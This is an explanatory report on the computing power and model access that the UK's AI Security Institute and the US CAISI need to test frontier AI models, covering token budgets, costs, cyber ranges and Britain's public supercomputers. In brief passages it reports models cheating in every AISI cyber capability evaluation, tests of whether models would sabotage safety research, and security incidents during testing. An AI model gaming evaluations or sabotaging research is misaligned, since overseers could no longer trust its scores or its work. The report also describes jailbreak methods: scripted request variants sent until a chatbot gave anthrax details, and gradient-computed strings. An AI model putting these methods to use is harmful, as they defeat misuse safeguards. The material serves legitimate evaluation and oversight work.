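# What government AI testers depend on: computing power and access to models

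## What do government AI testers do, and what do they need for it?

Several governments have state testing bodies, teams that run their own tests of advanced AI models. They try to find out whether a model could do serious harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and how well the developer's protections against misuse work. The best known are the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the UK and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US.

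The models that most interest government testers belong to a few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies keep the inner workings of their models secret and run them on their own or rented computers. A testing body therefore depends on others for computing power and access to the models. A government can buy computing power if it has the money, but access to a model before it goes on sale usually requires the developer's consent.

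### The testing bodies

The British body began in 2023 as a government task force. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that May, when the task force was a month old, and got them to promise to let it test their latest models before release. The task force became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and took its present name in February 2025. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory powers. In an early account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) called its work "a secondary check", left release decisions to the developers, and said it did not aim to declare any system safe.

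The AI Security Institute (AISI) is large for a body of this kind, with over 100 technical staff according to its website. TIME reports that it started with £100 million of public money, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported another £240 million for it in June 2025. The government announced £120 million more in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute's yearly budget is less certain. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* puts it at about £66 million.

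CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently in the autumn of 2026 to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its testing agreements and most writing about it use CAISI. NIST's profile, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to The Next Web.

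CAISI does this on very little money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts its funding for fiscal 2026 at $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years. At the hearing covered in that article, the sponsor of a bill that would double the funding said CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's.

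The American headcount is uncertain. The Next Web reports "200-odd staff", but $10 million spread over 200 people is $50,000 each for salaries, computers and everything else. If AISI has somewhat over 100 people, Transformer's ratio implies an American staff of a few dozen, which is more plausible.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act, whereas AISI and CAISI test by agreement. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have institutes similar to AISI, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express.

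### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Suppose the AI Security Institute (AISI) wants to know whether a new model, working alone, could break into a company's network. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI wrote before it changed its name, gives the fullest public description of how it would find out.

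Testers start work well before they receive the model. Staff first map how a skill could lead to harm: which steps an attacker has to take, which of them are hard for people today, and where a model might help. This risk modelling often requires secret information about real attackers, which is one reason to have a government do it. Other staff then build the task. For cyber skills, AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden somewhere in a target computer system. To get a baseline, staff give the same kind of task to people or to models already on the market. They also write down what they will run and what the report will look like, and have this plan reviewed in advance, because there may be no time once they have the model.

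Testers also need access to the model. In most cases the developer keeps the model's files and lets testers connect to it on the developer's servers. Beyond this connection, AISI wants a version of the model without trained refusals, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, permission to train the model further, and conversations with the company's engineers about how to get the best performance from it.

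Testers also need a secure place to work. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and a list of prompts that defeat its safeguards would be useful to criminals. AISI gives each group of staff only the information it needs and uses code names for every company and pre-release exercise. When a model can attack computers, testers also have to keep it inside an isolated system. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing in 2026.

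Testers give a model many attempts at a task, because a model that fails once may succeed on another try or with better instructions. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. Testers rewrite the prompts, adjust settings such as how random the output is, give the model tools like a web browser, or add software that feeds its results back to it for another try. They keep the tasks they practise on separate from those they score, because tuning a model on the scored tasks would make it look better than it is. AISI conceded in *Early lessons* that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get the most out of a model that a determined attacker would.

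The AI Security Institute sorts its testing into tiers by effort. A light round of automated tests takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If it turns up something worrying, a standard round with some manual work and expert attacks adds one to two weeks. The deepest round can take several weeks. It involves full expert teams and sometimes trials that compare people attempting a task with the model's help to others using, for example, only a search engine. The institute presented these tiers as an ideal it was still developing, but even very good staff can't complete the deepest round if the test window, the time between receiving a model and its release, is short.

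Grading is easy in the network example because the model either found the hidden text or did not. Testers can also give part marks for completed stages to see how close a failing model came. Open questions, such as those about laboratory methods, are harder to grade. For these, AISI has a second language model mark the answers against a scheme written by specialists, and checks its marks against those of human experts.

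Developers often get the results first, so that they can fix what the testers found. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's team of safeguard attackers, told the Times that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us." Ministers and security agencies also get the results, sometimes through few intermediaries. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to Transformer. The public sees only some of the results. AISI published findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it in April 2026, but TIME found in early 2025 that the institute often disclosed neither its results nor whether companies had acted on them.

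### Whose computers?

A test like this one uses two separate supplies of computing power. The tester can own or rent the machines that hold the imitation network, relay the model's commands, store the logs and analyse the scores. It can also use these machines to run open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone may download.

Testers cannot run a closed model on those machines because they do not have its weights. Inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs, happens on servers that the model's developer controls. Testers therefore need the developer to give them access, regardless of who pays for the inference. Doubling AISI's stock of chips would not let it query an unreleased model without that access.

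In the UK, for example, techUK's *Budget Bytes* lists £165 million of public money for a new National AI Biosecurity Initiative, alongside up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies deliver the full amount, they will contribute more than the government.

### Kinds of access

"Access" can mean anything from using a chat window to having a copy of the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the distinctions that most of the debate relies on.

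With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. The Times reporter watched AISI staff work this way. They asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and when it refused, they had a program send thousands of variations of the request until the chatbot answered one.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. If the model refuses a dangerous request, these probabilities would show whether the refusal was nearly certain or a close call that a slightly different prompt might reverse.

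White-box access gives a tester full use of a model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes) and its gradients, which show how a small change in one part of the calculation would alter the result. With gradients, a tester can calculate which odd string of characters would make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, while a black-box tester has to guess. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester may run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it.

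Outside-the-box access is information about how the developer trained the model, how its safeguards work, and what internal tests found. If a company discloses that it tuned its filter mostly on English text, testers know to try other languages.

Fine-tuning access, which is permission to train the model further on the tester's own data, doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Casper and colleagues count it as a white-box technique, but a developer can also offer it as a service, in which the tester uploads examples and the developer trains the model on its own machines without sharing the weights. AISI asks for it in that form. A tester might upload a few thousand questions and answers on virology and see whether the model then solves laboratory problems it previously failed.

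A helpful-only model is a version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. The ordinary version refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous bacterium, so testers can't tell whether it could give working instructions. The helpful-only version answers, and an expert can judge whether the answer would work. The Next Web reports that developers often send models with reduced safeguards to CAISI for this reason.

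Different tests need different combinations of these. The computing needs in the table follow from where the model has to run.

| Kind of test | Access it needs | Computing power it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what can the model do? | Black-box at the least; a helpful-only model to see past refusals | Inference on the developer's servers for a closed model; the tester's own machines for the task environment |
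| Safeguards: can a user get around the protections? | Black-box access to the version customers will get; better with safeguards that can be switched off one at a time, and details of their design | Inference for a large number of attempts, again on the developer's servers |
| Model internals: what goes on inside? | White-box, or de facto white-box | Machines that can hold the whole model: the tester's if it has the weights, otherwise the developer's |
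| Effect of further training: what could someone turn it into? | Fine-tuning access | Training as well as inference, on the developer's servers or, with the weights, on the tester's |

Only for an open-weight model can the tester supply everything in the last column itself.

### Depth and independence

There are two standards for judging a government testing body. One is depth, meaning what its tests can detect. A danger found by a shallow test is still a valid finding, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence, because the model may have a dangerous ability that the testers lacked the time, attempts or access to bring out. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the science was not strong enough to rule out all risks, and that, with the access AISI then had, some experiments that would give more confidence could "only be conducted at the labs". In early 2025 the institute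 also lacked the infrastructure and expertise to examine a model's weights.

Testers are independent to the extent that they decide what to test, when and how to test it, and what to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that uses non-public information. AISI makes some of these decisions itself. It designs its own tasks and keeps its methods confidential. It also chooses models by estimated risk, using signs such as how much computing power went into training, but before release it can choose only from the models developers offer.

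Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence, and political influence is a real concern for a government body. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had since been asked to report informally to a White House office. NIST has still issued guidance for companies under the centre's new name, on handling incidents during training and evaluation, but this does not replace published test results. Foreign governments can also affect testers' access to models. In October 2026 The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* referred to reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers.

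Government testers cannot always test a model in depth and stay independent of its developer, as AISI's founders learned in 2023. According to TIME, the government first asked the companies for their models' weights. The companies refused, and officials dropped the request, partly because the planned tests would work through a chat interface and partly because they thought it more important to stay on good terms with the companies. But they insisted on assurance that company employees could not watch tests run on company servers, since a developer that knew the questions could adjust its model to pass. The companies agreed to keep no logs of AISI's tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves. AISI agreed not to enter classified information, so its staff ask about a harmless virus when they would like to ask about a dangerous one.

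## How much computing power does an evaluation use?

The computing power an evaluation uses depends mostly on how long the testers let the model work. A chatbot's answer to a single question may take only a few hundred tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. But many of the most important tests now involve AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. An agent runs a command, reads the result, decides what to try next, and repeats this until it finishes or reaches its token budget, the cap on how many tokens it may read and write in one attempt. Because an agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, one attempt can use tens of millions of tokens.

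The token budget also affects the score. Suppose an agent uses its first million tokens trying to get into a network by a route that doesn't work. If the budget is one million tokens, the testers record a failure, but with ten million the agent can notice its mistake, try something else and perhaps succeed. Testers can also use the extra tokens for new attempts. If the success rate is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

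### What a low token budget hides

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports how scores change as the token budget grows. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. The researchers ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five public benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. They also used results from two of AISI's own cyber tests: a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Budgets ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the test.

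The set-up was deliberately simple, to show what anyone could get from the models without special skill. When an agent's record of its work grew too long, the model wrote a summary to replace the older part. Agents could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and an attempt succeeded if any of them was correct. Each model made ten attempts at every task in the public benchmarks. In five of the ten, the software told the agent whether each answer was right.

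The table shows the average gain when the researchers raised the budget above what published evaluations typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
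| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are imprecise. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, and McFadyen and colleagues give it a margin of 11 points either way. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when agents learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they did not. The lower figure is probably closer to ordinary use, since a person with a hard question rarely has someone to mark the answers. Hackers find out whether a break-in has worked, so this feedback is more realistic in the cyber tests, where agents always received it.

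AISI found that increasing the token budget tenfold, from 1 million to 10 million, raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. This gain looks small partly because published software tests already use large budgets. On HealthBench, extra tokens hardly helped. METR (2026), a research organisation that also tests AI models, considers a raw score good enough when extra spending barely changes it, but wants a measure that accounts for spending when the gains are large.

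Larger token budgets improve results substantially in cyber tests. On about 8% of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, agents succeeded only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million. The results of all ten models that attempted this set were still improving at the 50-million cap. No model completed The Last Ones, a test that would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million. When AISI earlier compared seven models on two simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

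A low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on one that would take an hour, and billions on one that would take a week. The estimate comes only from cyber and software tasks, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend. Long tasks tend to be more worrying, since a real attack on a company takes many steps.

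AISI also expressed the effect as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, the horizon on cyber tasks was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A minister who saw only the first number would not know that the models could do tasks that take a person more than a full working day. The low budget also understated how fast models were improving. Over the past year's releases, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

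AISI had used the lower figure, 2.5 million tokens per task, for an earlier estimate of the cyber trend. In a joint exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the British, Australian and EU testing bodies used the same limit for their baseline tests of two open models, with ten attempts per task. By March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular had concluded in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that recent models need much larger budgets.

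The necessary token budget is also likely to keep rising, because newer models generally benefit more from extra tokens than older ones do. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is looking for ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones. It has also released a tool, optstop, which, according to AISI, keeps a test running where the result is uncertain and stops it where the estimate is already precise.

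### What a Zero Energy run costs

AISI's hardest cyber test so far, Zero Energy, gives an idea of how much money and time these budgets involve. It is a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks. The model starts without any login details on a computer connected to a fictional company's network. It has to recover the scrambled password of the administrator who controls the company's research systems. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, this one has no deliberately planted way in.

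AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, succeeded in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429 per solve. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

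At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs cost about $2,000 in total. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Even a small team's salaries over that time would come to many times the cost of the tokens.

Outsiders have sometimes greatly overestimated the cost of such tests. In *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, Crosley traces the origin of a widely repeated estimate of $12,500 for one 100-million-token attempt by Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The estimate charged every token at the price for text the model writes, which is five times the price for text it reads. AISI later put the cost of a run of that size at roughly $85 with one of Anthropic's cheaper Opus models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $2.30 per million tokens.

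At that run's average pace, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would have ended it after about half an hour. Even a cap of 50 million would have turned at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes into failures. Time limits can do the same. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an academic benchmark with different tasks, stops agents after two hours. GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed Zero Energy every time under that limit.

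Future tests could cost more or less than this one. A mistake in the range's router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, so a corrected version may take longer to solve. But the newer Astra model needed much less time and money than its predecessor for the same task.

### A seven-day test window

Test windows vary, but suppose a developer gives testers a model seven days, or 168 hours, before release. At 42.6 hours a run, one instance of GPT-6 Astra (a single agent working alone) would complete three runs in 127.8 hours. A fourth would finish after 170.4 hours, more than two hours late. This assumes that the testers start at once, never change the set-up, need no time to write their report and have no technical failures. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure problem cut short one of AISI's GPT-6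 Astra runs.

Three failed runs are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. If a model can break in on one run in ten, three independent runs will all fail 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With twelve runs, the chance of missing the ability falls to 28%. But twelve runs of 42.6 hours each would take three weeks if done one after another. To finish in one week, the testers have to run at least four agents at a time.

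Each of those agents needs its own copy of the simulated network, or they would interfere with each other. Testers can buy this service, and SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises hosting for many such networks at once. Testers also need the developer to set high rate limits, which cap how much text a customer may process per minute. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run averaged about 79,000 tokens a minute, so twelve agents running at once would need a limit of around 950,000 tokens a minute.

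AISI almost certainly ran some of its agents in parallel. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, which is 96 hours at most. The twelve runs would have taken 124 hours one after another, even if six had matched the fastest time and the other six had taken the median time.

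Testers need more computing power to run a whole set of tasks. AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts each and a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, would take 17.75 billion tokens if every attempt used its full budget. At GPT-6.2 Astra's average price on Zero Energy, that would cost about $41,000, or 0.4% of CAISI's yearly funding of $10 million. However, a single agent working at the same model's average pace would need 156 days. Finishing in a week would take 23 agents running continuously, and the developer decides whether testers may run that many.

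Some tasks might not fit into a week. In a test by the research group Epoch that AISI cites, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing computer program. At the Zero Energy pace, a billion tokens would take 211 hours, or nearly nine days, but cost only about $2,300. Running more agents would not necessarily help. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget across several shorter attempts worked least well on tasks where an agent builds on its earlier work inside a computer system, as a hacker does in a network. Faster servers would shorten the run, but for a closed model, the developer has to provide those too.

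Time and rate limits therefore constrain testers more than money does at today's prices. That could change for a small body if very long tasks become routine. Running 100 tasks five times each, at a billion tokens per attempt, would cost about $1.15 million for every model tested, more than a tenth of CAISI's funding.

Testers also have to find out what happened in each run. AISI's automated tests produce thousands of transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. AISI staff analysed 6,390 transcripts for the case study in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found problems such as refusals and faulty tools, which can make a capable model look weak. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Checking for these problems also takes up part of the test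 window.

### Running a model on the tester's own chips

Testers who have a model's weights, as with an open-weight model, can run it themselves without rate limits, but they need enough chips to do so. To run quickly, a model has to fit in the chips' memory, so the largest models need many chips working together.

A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up about 1,000 gigabytes (GB) if each parameter is stored in one byte. Testers using chips with 96 GB of memory each would need at least 11 of them, since 1,000 divided by 96 is 10.4. Storing the parameters more precisely, at two bytes each, would double the memory needed. Compressing them to half a byte each would halve it but might make the model slightly worse.

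Training the model further takes much more memory. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the parameter, and four for each of two running averages that guide the training. A trillion parameters therefore take 16,000 GB, or at least 167 chips.

Lighter methods avoid most of this. One of them, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of new ones. If there are 1% as many new parameters as original ones, they need about 160 GB on top of the original model's 1,000 GB.

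| Use of a one-trillion-parameter model | Memory needed | Minimum number of 96 GB chips |
|---|---|---|
| Running it, at half a byte per parameter | 500 GB | 6 |
| Running it, at one byte per parameter | 1,000 GB | 11 |
| Running it, at two bytes per parameter | 2,000 GB | 21 |
| Light training of an added 1% | 1,160 GB | 13 |
| Full further training | 16,000 GB | 167 |

These figures are minimums because they leave out the memory for the text the model is working on, which grows with every agent the testers run at once, and for the intermediate results of training. The lighter method may also change the model less than full training would, so testers who use it might miss a dangerous ability that someone with 167 chips could bring out through full training.

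Assuming a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, 11 chips for a week cost about $5,500 and 167 chips about $84,000. A well-funded testing body can afford either, but it also needs to be able to get that many connected chips when it needs them.

### Who pays for inference?

It is unclear who pays when a government tests a closed model. AISI's *More compute, more capability* does not say who paid for the tokens, and Help Net Security does not say who paid for the Zero Energy runs. Diario TI reports that the dollar figures for Zero Energy use public prices, so they show what an ordinary customer would have paid. AISI may have paid that much, less or nothing. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before OpenAI released it, so the model may not have had a public price at the time.

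A testing body could pay the normal price from its own budget, or the developer could give it free credits or set up a special connection for testers at no charge. McFadyen and colleagues write that Anthropic "provided" a version of Mythos Preview to AISI, which would fit any of these arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised credits for the UK's biosecurity initiative, but that promise does not show how AISI pays for its evaluations. The published figure for CAISI's funding likewise does not show how much, if anything, the centre spends on inference.

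The sums are small, so who pays affects a testing body's control over the tests more than its budget. A body that pays for its own tokens can run another fifty attempts when a result looks worrying, if the rate limit allows, while one that relies on free credits may have to ask the developer for more.

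## Where do state testing bodies get their computing power?

A testing body needs computers it owns, rents or borrows to run an open-weight model, train one further or host a simulated network. AISI has been promised a share of Britain's public supercomputers, and it runs its everyday research on Amazon's cloud.

### Britain's public supercomputers

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The government pays for them, and the universities of Bristol and Cambridge run them. Researchers, public bodies and small companies can use them for free. The government set aside £100 million for the project in its spring 2023 budget. It tripled that sum in November, according to *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder.

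Isambard-AI is the much larger machine. Bristol's supercomputing centre began work on it in late 2023 with no data centre or operations team, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. The centre finished a first phase of 168 chips in summer 2024 and opened the full machine in July 2025. TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used* puts the government's contribution at £225 million. Nvidia made the chips and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supplied the system. *Isambard-AI* (2024), a technical paper written before the machine was finished, gives its speed as over 21 exaFLOPS, or 21 quintillion calculations a second, at the low precision that suits AI work.

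Official figures for the number of chips differ slightly. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, updated in June 2026, gives 5,448. So does a minister's written answer from April 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An earlier call for proposals, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), gives 5,444. The higher figure matches the design in the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, which describes 1,362 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) with four chips each. The lower figure is one node short, perhaps because a node was out of service when officials wrote the call or because someone miscounted. The difference is too small to affect any estimate of capacity.

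Dawn has 1,024 Intel chips in a system from Dell. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to increase AIRR's capacity at Cambridge sixfold by the spring, using AMD chips, according to the UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*. The upgrade may have been delayed, since the minister still counted only the Intel chips in late April, and officials did not add AMD to the list of partners in the UK government's *AI Research Resource* (2025) until 25 August.

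The government expects to have invested about £350 million in the two machines by 2030. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), it promised over £1 billion to expand AIRR to 420 exaFLOPS by 2030, twenty times its 2025 capacity. It plans to combine new supercomputers with rented cloud capacity, and to use several suppliers so that Britain does not rely too heavily on one. But Nvidia, HPE, Intel, Dell and AMD are all American. Using several of them protects Britain if one fails or raises its prices, but much less if American export policy changes.

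### AISI's share

In 2023 the UK government promised the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's forerunner, priority access to these machines. Engineers at Bristol confirmed in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) that Isambard-AI had to support AISI's mission. The 2025 roadmap then guaranteed AISI a "dedicated" track, meaning capacity that AISI allocates according to its own needs.

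The roadmap does not give the size of that track in chips, hours or pounds. AISI tells job applicants only that its staff have "substantial" computing resources. The government has been more open about start-ups. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* values their access to AIRR at around £20 million a year. In June 2026 the state-backed Sovereign AI fund announced that it was doubling the computing power for the start-ups it supports. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the fund had received over 200 applications in three months, totalling more than 67 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour).

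Isambard-AI could not meet that demand in a year even if it had no other users. Running all 5,448 chips for all 8,760 hours would yield about 47.7 million GPU-hours, and maintenance and idle time make the real total lower. The table compares this maximum with the amounts AIRR has offered to outside applicants.

| Access route | GPU-hours per project | Share of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum | Equivalent number of chips running all year |
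|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway (first-time users) | up to 10,000 | 0.02% | 1 |
| Rapid Access (small companies) | up to 20,000 | 0.04% | 2 |
| Innovator (larger projects) | 50,000 to 150,000 | 0.1% to 0.3% | 6 to 17 |
| AI open access call | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 0.1% to 2.9% | 6 to 160 |

The amounts in the last row come from UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*. This call, which closed in July 2026, was for outside researchers and developers, so its limits don't indicate how much AISI receives.

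A week of full further training on a one-trillion-parameter model uses about 28,000 GPU-hours with the minimum of 167 chips, so an award of 1.4 million GPU-hours would cover 50 weeks. If AISI gets even 3% of Isambard-AI, it can do a great deal of work on open-weight models.

### Which AISI work ran on Isambard-AI?

The clearest published example comes from an outside group, Geodesic Research. In the acknowledgments of *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), Geodesic thanks AISI for access to Isambard-AI and says the work would not have been possible without this support. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a Geodesic project with AISI on whether science fiction can make AI models misbehave. The team built language models from scratch to control everything the models learned from, and wrote fake news, research articles and fiction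 about AI as training data.

AISI therefore passes some of its computing time on to other researchers. But for the *Neologisms* paper, Geodesic still needed credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate training text and to have language models grade results.

The website AI Tech Connect describes Isambard-AI as AISI's "primary evaluation rig" and says that AISI used it to test whether AI models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which reports those tests, does not mention Isambard-AI or any other supercomputer. The researchers tested three of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5, which are all closed. To run them on Isambard-AI, AISI would have needed their weights, and nothing in the paper suggests that it had them. AI Tech Connect also says that Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user and simulated the tools,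 but the researchers used Sonnet 4.5.

Using a public supercomputer did not make the study independent of the companies whose closed models it tested, contrary to AI Tech Connect's main argument. According to a footnote in the paper, the researchers had a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 but had to use the released version for one comparison because of "availability issues". They do not explain these issues, but more chips in Bristol would not have given them access to an Anthropic model they could not reach.

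AISI may well have run other evaluations on Isambard-AI without naming the machine. Published sources show that AISI controls some of the machine's computing time, but they don't show that AISI does most of its testing there.

### What a shared supercomputer is good for

A machine like Isambard-AI is most useful when testers have a model's weights. They can then run as many copies as their share of the machine allows, record the model's activations, and train it further on any data they like. Because they run the model themselves, the developer doesn't see their questions or set a rate limit.

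Further training is especially valuable because it can show whether a safeguard lasts. In October 2026 AISI published an assessment of open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked, but AISI found that it might not survive fine-tuning. A tester can discover this only by training the model again, which is easy with open weights and enough chips.

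Isambard-AI is less suited to urgent work because its scheduler, Slurm, holds each job until enough chips are free. More than 350 projects were running on the machine in January 2026, according to another ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. If a worrying open-weight model came out on a Monday and ministers wanted an answer by Friday, a job that needed 167 chips, which take up 42 nodes, could lose half the available time if it waited two days to start.

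AISI's dedicated track could solve this problem if it sets chips aside for AISI, because the job could then start at once. If the track only gives AISI a budget of hours, the job may still have to wait. The roadmap also allows for rapid use of AIRR in emergencies, including "security scenarios", but this would be a poor basis for routine testing.

The rules on secret information are a firmer limit. Alam and colleagues explain that only Official, the lowest of Britain's three classification levels, applies to Isambard-AI, because it is a national research facility. This is awkward for AISI, which the government set up partly because national security tests require very sensitive knowledge, as the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued. AISI has also agreed not to enter classified information on developers' servers. A test built around real intelligence on a weapons programme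 would therefore need another, more secure system, even if the model were open-weight.

Isambard-AI, in Bristol, is probably also a bad place to let AI agents practise hacking. Cloud companies usually keep customers apart by giving each one a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. Alam and colleagues write that Isambard-AI could not readily use virtual machines because its users need the full speed of the hardware. The centre relies instead on identity checks, short-lived access passes, separate networks and a security company that watches for threats around the clock. Staff outside the centre can also cut off a user in an emergency.

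These measures are designed mainly to control who gets in, rather than to contain an agent trying to break out of its own part of the system, a few nodes away from other people's research. AISI could run the model in Bristol and build the target network somewhere else, but it would have to secure the link between them.

### AISI's cloud platform

AISI built its internal research platform on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, according to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. Researchers work from virtual machines on the platform, where they write and run their tests, store data and send requests to the companies whose models they are testing.

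In June 2026, AISI released a public guide to its methods that described five parts of a system for testing AI models. The first runs and scores the tests. The second isolates untrusted code, with stronger containment for riskier work. The third handles researchers' requests to model companies, recording them and controlling costs. The fourth provides each researcher's machine, data and everyday computing power. The fifth gives access to "supercomputer-scale inference" for the largest open-weight models. AISI did not name a supercomputer in its announcement, but Isambard-AI is the obvious candidate.

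Cloud machines suit evaluations because testers need computing power in bursts. AISI might need a dozen copies of a simulated network one week and none the next, and a cloud customer can rent the machines to run them for just that week. The cloud also lets testers start without waiting for a shared machine, although the most powerful chips can be scarce there too.

AISI's engineering documents do not include the price or length of its arrangement with Amazon. A £5 million AISI contract on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, pays for outside research and evaluations, not cloud services. AISI's parent department may buy cloud services through a wider government agreement, in which case AISI's share of the bill would not have its own contract notice.

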